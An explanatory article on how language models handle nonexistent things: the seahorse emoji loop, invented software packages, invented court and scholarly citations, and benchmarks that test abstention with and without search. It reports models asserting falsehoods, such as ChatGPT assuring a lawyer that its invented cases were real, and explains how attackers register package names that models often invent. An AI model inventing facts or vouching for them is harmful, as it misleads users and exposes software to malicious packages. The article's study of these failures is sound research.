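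The AI researcher Theia Vogel investigated the behaviour in a post called *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* A passage quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji* suggests that models treat the emoji as real because many people in the training data believe it exists, and because so many other sea creatures have emoji that it is reasonable to assume the seahorse does too. Someone proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018. Which animals have emoji is arbitrary, so a sensible generalization can still be wrong.

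To explain the loops, Vogel used the logit lens, a method that applies a model's final output step to the residual stream at earlier layers. This shows which token the model would produce if it stopped there. Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, recounts the finding that late layers contain something like "seahorse + emoji". The output step then scores each token *t* by how well its own list of numbers, *u<sub>t</sub>*, matches the final activations, *h*:

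score of *t* = *u<sub>t</sub>* · *h*

Suppose that the lists have only three entries, for "sea creature", "horse" and "emoji", and that *h* is (1, 1, 2). A seahorse emoji at (1, 1, 1) would score 4. A fish emoji at (1, 0, 1) and a horse emoji at (0, 1, 1) score 3 each, and the word "seahorse" at (1, 1, 0) scores 2. With no seahorse emoji available, the model prints a fish or a horse. That emoji then becomes part of the text the model is continuing, so it can register the mistake and try again. Brian Huang gives a similar account in a passage quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*

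Spicker concludes that this is not a factual error and that no amount of factual training data would fix it, because the gap is in the model's vocabulary. That seems too strong. The model starts to print the emoji because it wrongly treats it as real, and a model that had learned otherwise would have no reason to start. A missing token also doesn't mean a missing emoji, since models can write many real emoji as several tokens. The vocabulary gap may explain what a model outputs after answering that the emoji exists, but not why it gives that answer.

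Later models gave better answers. In *is there a seahorse emoji?*, a 2026 poll by the AI company Opper, five of six models answered no, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi K2.5 answered that Unicode had approved the emoji in March 2020 and gave its code point as U+1F9AC, which belongs to the bison. Anyone can refute such a claim in seconds by looking up the code point. Kimi K2.5 was also the only model to answer that the emoji exists in a second Opper poll, *is there such thing as a seahorse emoji*.

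The first poll doesn't show that these models would avoid the loop if asked to print the emoji. Each model answered only once and was asked whether the emoji exists, whereas a request to print it assumes that it does. *PhantomBench* shows, using invented names, that models can deny that something exists when asked directly and still describe it when a question assumes it exists. Three of the five correct answers also referred to Unicode versions only up to 15.1, although version 17.0 was already out. They were right about the seahorse but could have been wrong about a newer emoji.

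People have written about the absence of a seahorse emoji, which is not true of most nonexistent things. Sonar Pro, one of the models in the poll, quoted a statement by the reference site Emojipedia that there has never been an official seahorse emoji. Gemini and Meta AI already had information about Vogel's post when heise asked them. A model can now learn or look up this absence as an ordinary fact, so its success with the seahorse emoji is little evidence of how it would handle *Starlight Reverie*.

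### Invented software packages

Programmers build software from packages of code that other people have published. Python programmers mostly download them from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm. If a model recommends a package that isn't in the registry, the standard installation command fails. Anyone can look up whether a package is in the public registry, but one that is missing there may still exist elsewhere, such as in a company's private registry.

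In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often language models invent software packages. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million package references in that code, 19.7% were to packages that did not exist. The average was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. These rates are per recommended package and come from older models, so they do not show how often current models invent packages or how often a bad recommendation reaches finished software.

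Unlike an emoji, a missing package is easy for an outsider to create. Attackers can register a name that models often invent and fill the package with malicious code. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced invented packages, 43% of the invented names came back in all ten attempts, so an attacker can predict which names to register. Once a name is registered, looking it up succeeds even though the model made it up, so a programmer also has to check who published the package, when, and whether it does what the model described.

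### Invented citations

No single list contains every court decision or scholarly article, but a citation gives a place to look. A legal citation usually gives a volume and page in a series of law reports, and an article's citation gives a journal, volume and page. If that page contains something else, the citation is wrong, but the case or article may still exist because the page number could be mistyped. A second search by the names of the parties or authors helps to tell an invention from a typing error.

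The search has to use a source independent of the model. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a lawyer filed a document that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and was told that it was, and that the others could be found in the main legal databases. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which courts dealt with material invented by AI, mostly citations. It had several hundred entries by the end of 2025. These entries prove that the problem reaches courts in many places, but they cannot show how common it is. The number of entries depends on three things:

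entries = filings written with AI × share with invented material × share that a court notices and discusses

The number of new entries in the database depends on how many filings use AI, how often models invent citations, and what share of the invented citations courts notice. If lawyers used AI in twice as many filings and courts noticed 1.5 times as large a share of the invented citations, new entries would triple even if models invented citations no more often than before. Entries could also rise while models improved. The database also does not record how often someone wrongly dismissed a real but obscure case as invented.

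Estimating how often models invent citations requires a full set of citations, both good and bad. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had two models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 citations. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were invented. Both models are long out of date, and the percentages apply only to requests of this kind.

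### Searching 3.4 billion documents

Most things people ask about have no official list. A dictionary can look like an official list of words, but it leaves out many that English speakers can form and understand. Spicker describes Reddit reports of models denying that "ununderstandable" is a word, sometimes because it isn't in dictionaries. If the reports are accurate, these models treated an incomplete list as complete.

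For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen searched 3.4 billion documents from Dolma, a collection that includes web pages, books, academic papers and code. Because the search tool is case-sensitive, they tried four versions of each name. They had made 109,573 candidate names by recombining real ones, and 31,001 of these, more than a quarter, appeared in the documents. They rejected those names and later removed some of the rest to avoid repetitive patterns.

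Having no match is good evidence of nonexistence because real technical terms and named events usually leave some written record, and 3.4 billion documents is a large sample of what people have written. But it isn't proof. The documents stop in 2023, so they miss anything named since. An exact search also misses different spellings, such as "constant flow element" for "constantflow element". And it tests only the wording. The "Delta Air train crash" has no match, but an accident fitting that description could be known by another name. This is a greater concern for the invented entities than for the terms, because two human raters found the entities less specific than rare real ones, averaging 2.64 out of 5 against 3.62.

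The counts allow a rough estimate of what the search missed. Among the rejected candidates, 3,402 appeared in the documents exactly once and 1,895 exactly twice. An estimator related to Good–Turing, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984, uses these two numbers to put a lower limit on how many items could have appeared but did not:

3,402² / (2 × 1,895) ≈ 3,050

That is 3.9% of the 78,572 candidates without a match. The estimate treats appearances as independent, although web pages often copy each other. It also covers any phrase that someone might write, whether or not it names a real thing.

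Jung and Gonen ran two further checks on 2,260 of the names. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google Search to check whether each thing existed, and it flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. Another 150 searches returned an error or an empty reply, so the share among usable replies was 4.9%. Some of the flags may be mistakes. The model was not a neutral judge, since it had accepted about 160 of these names as real when it answered without search.

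In the second check, the model suggested 6,269 variants of the names, each intended to preserve the original meaning. For 156 names, or 6.9%, at least one variant appeared in Dolma. This is an upper bound because some variants changed the meaning, as when "vibratory coefficients" became "vibration coefficients". The researchers inspected 42 of these names and found that 13 had variants that meant something else. If the rest are similar, about 4.8% of all the names have a variant in Dolma with the same meaning.

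Removing the flagged names changed each hallucination rate by at most 1.12 percentage points, and removing those with variants changed each by at most 1.70. Errors of this size hardly affect an average over a thousand names. They matter more to someone asking about a single name, and the 4.6% would not apply to that question, since most names people ask about are real.

### What web search adds

A search tool can help with both kinds of question. It can supply live data and recent news, and confirm that the 2036 election hasn't taken place. For an invented title, it lets the model check a much larger record than its own memory, which lowers *m*. Jung and Gonen noticed that the web versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often search before answering, and that this helps them abstain on invented names, probably because the search finds no match.

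They argue, without measurements, that search leaves several problems unsolved. A rare term may bring up a few pages that mention it without explaining it, and the model may invent the rest. In languages other than English, search may find too little about real things, which would make models abstain too often. If half of the real novels in some language aren't mentioned online, and nine in ten titles people ask about are real, a search that finds nothing leaves only an 18% chance that the novel doesn't exist. Some organizations, for example in health care or national security, also cannot let a model send queries to the web.

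A careful reply includes where the model looked. If the model writes "I found no novel with this title in the British Library's catalogue" rather than "there is no such novel", the reader can tell what to try next.

When nothing matches a query, search engines usually return the closest pages they have rather than a blank result. The model then has to decide whether any of those pages is about the thing it searched for.

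### Search agents that find too much

*HopRefusalBench* tests this decision with 889 questions that take two to five steps to answer, where one step in each has no answer. One question asks for the release date of the first number-one pop hit by the English scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica*. That scientist is Isaac Newton, who had no such hit. GPT-5.4's first search returned enough evidence to reveal the problem, but the model went on to connect Newton with the singer Olivia Newton-John and gave the release date of her song "Magic".

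Ten models answered each question once from memory and once with a search tool they could use up to eight times. The tool searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The models were not told that they could abstain. A reply counted as correct only if the model declined to answer, asked for clarification or qualified its answer for the right reason. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search | Correct replies lost | Failures rescued | Searches ran out |
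|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4 | 42.9 | 20.4 | 16.9 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6 | 26.8 | 42.9 | 6.9 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 25.2 | 36.4 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4 | 16.2 | 67.3 | 7.5 | 54.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5 | 13.8 | 64.2 | 6.7 | 50.4 |

"Correct replies lost" is the share of questions a model handled correctly from memory but not with search, and "failures rescued" is the reverse. They have different denominators and combine as follows:

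correct with search = correct without × (1 − share lost) + (1 − correct without) × share rescued

For GPT-5.4, this is 0.285 × 0.636 + 0.715 × 0.099, or about 25%. Search lowered the scores of nine of the ten models. Only Qwen3.5-397B improved, and its 42.9% was the best result.

In one of the lost cases, a question assumed that the retired athlete Bo Jackson currently plays for a team. Working from memory, Kimi K2.5 objected to the assumption. With search, it found that he was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated this as playing for them, and answered the question.

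Scores fell partly because of the test's rules. A model failed a question if it used all eight searches without writing a reply, and Qwen3.6-27B did this more than half the time. It gave made-up answers less often with search (26.1%) than without it (47.2%). So for some models, search mainly replaced wrong answers with no answer. A developer could make the model reply when its searches run out, though the reply might still be wrong. GPT-5.4 almost never ran out of searches, and its rate of made-up answers rose from 68.8% without search to 72.7% with it.

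The models also ran without their reasoning modes, and an old copy of Wikipedia is much smaller than the live web. Switching to a 2019 copy hardly changed the results for Qwen3.5-397B, but the two copies are so similar that this is little evidence about the web as a whole.

Even when a retrieved document contained enough evidence to show what was wrong with the question, models kept searching and then made up an answer in 15.8% to 42.4% of such runs, depending on the model. When models did decline, they gave the right reason at least 84.7% of the time, which suggests that they sometimes failed to act on evidence they could interpret correctly.

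All ten models in *HopRefusalBench* scored higher on false premises (17.1% to 59.0%) than on questions whose answers nobody knows (11.0% to 27.4%). In *AbstentionBench*, models without search did better on unknown answers than on questionable assumptions. *HopRefusalBench* attributes its result to the kind of evidence that search can find. A page about Bo Jackson's retirement directly contradicts the question's premise, but there may be no page saying that nobody knows who will host the 2050 Olympics, so a model has no clear signal to stop searching. Asking who wrote *Starlight Reverie* also involves a false premise, but searching for the answer would be more like searching for the 2050 host, because there is rarely a page saying that an invented title doesn't exist.
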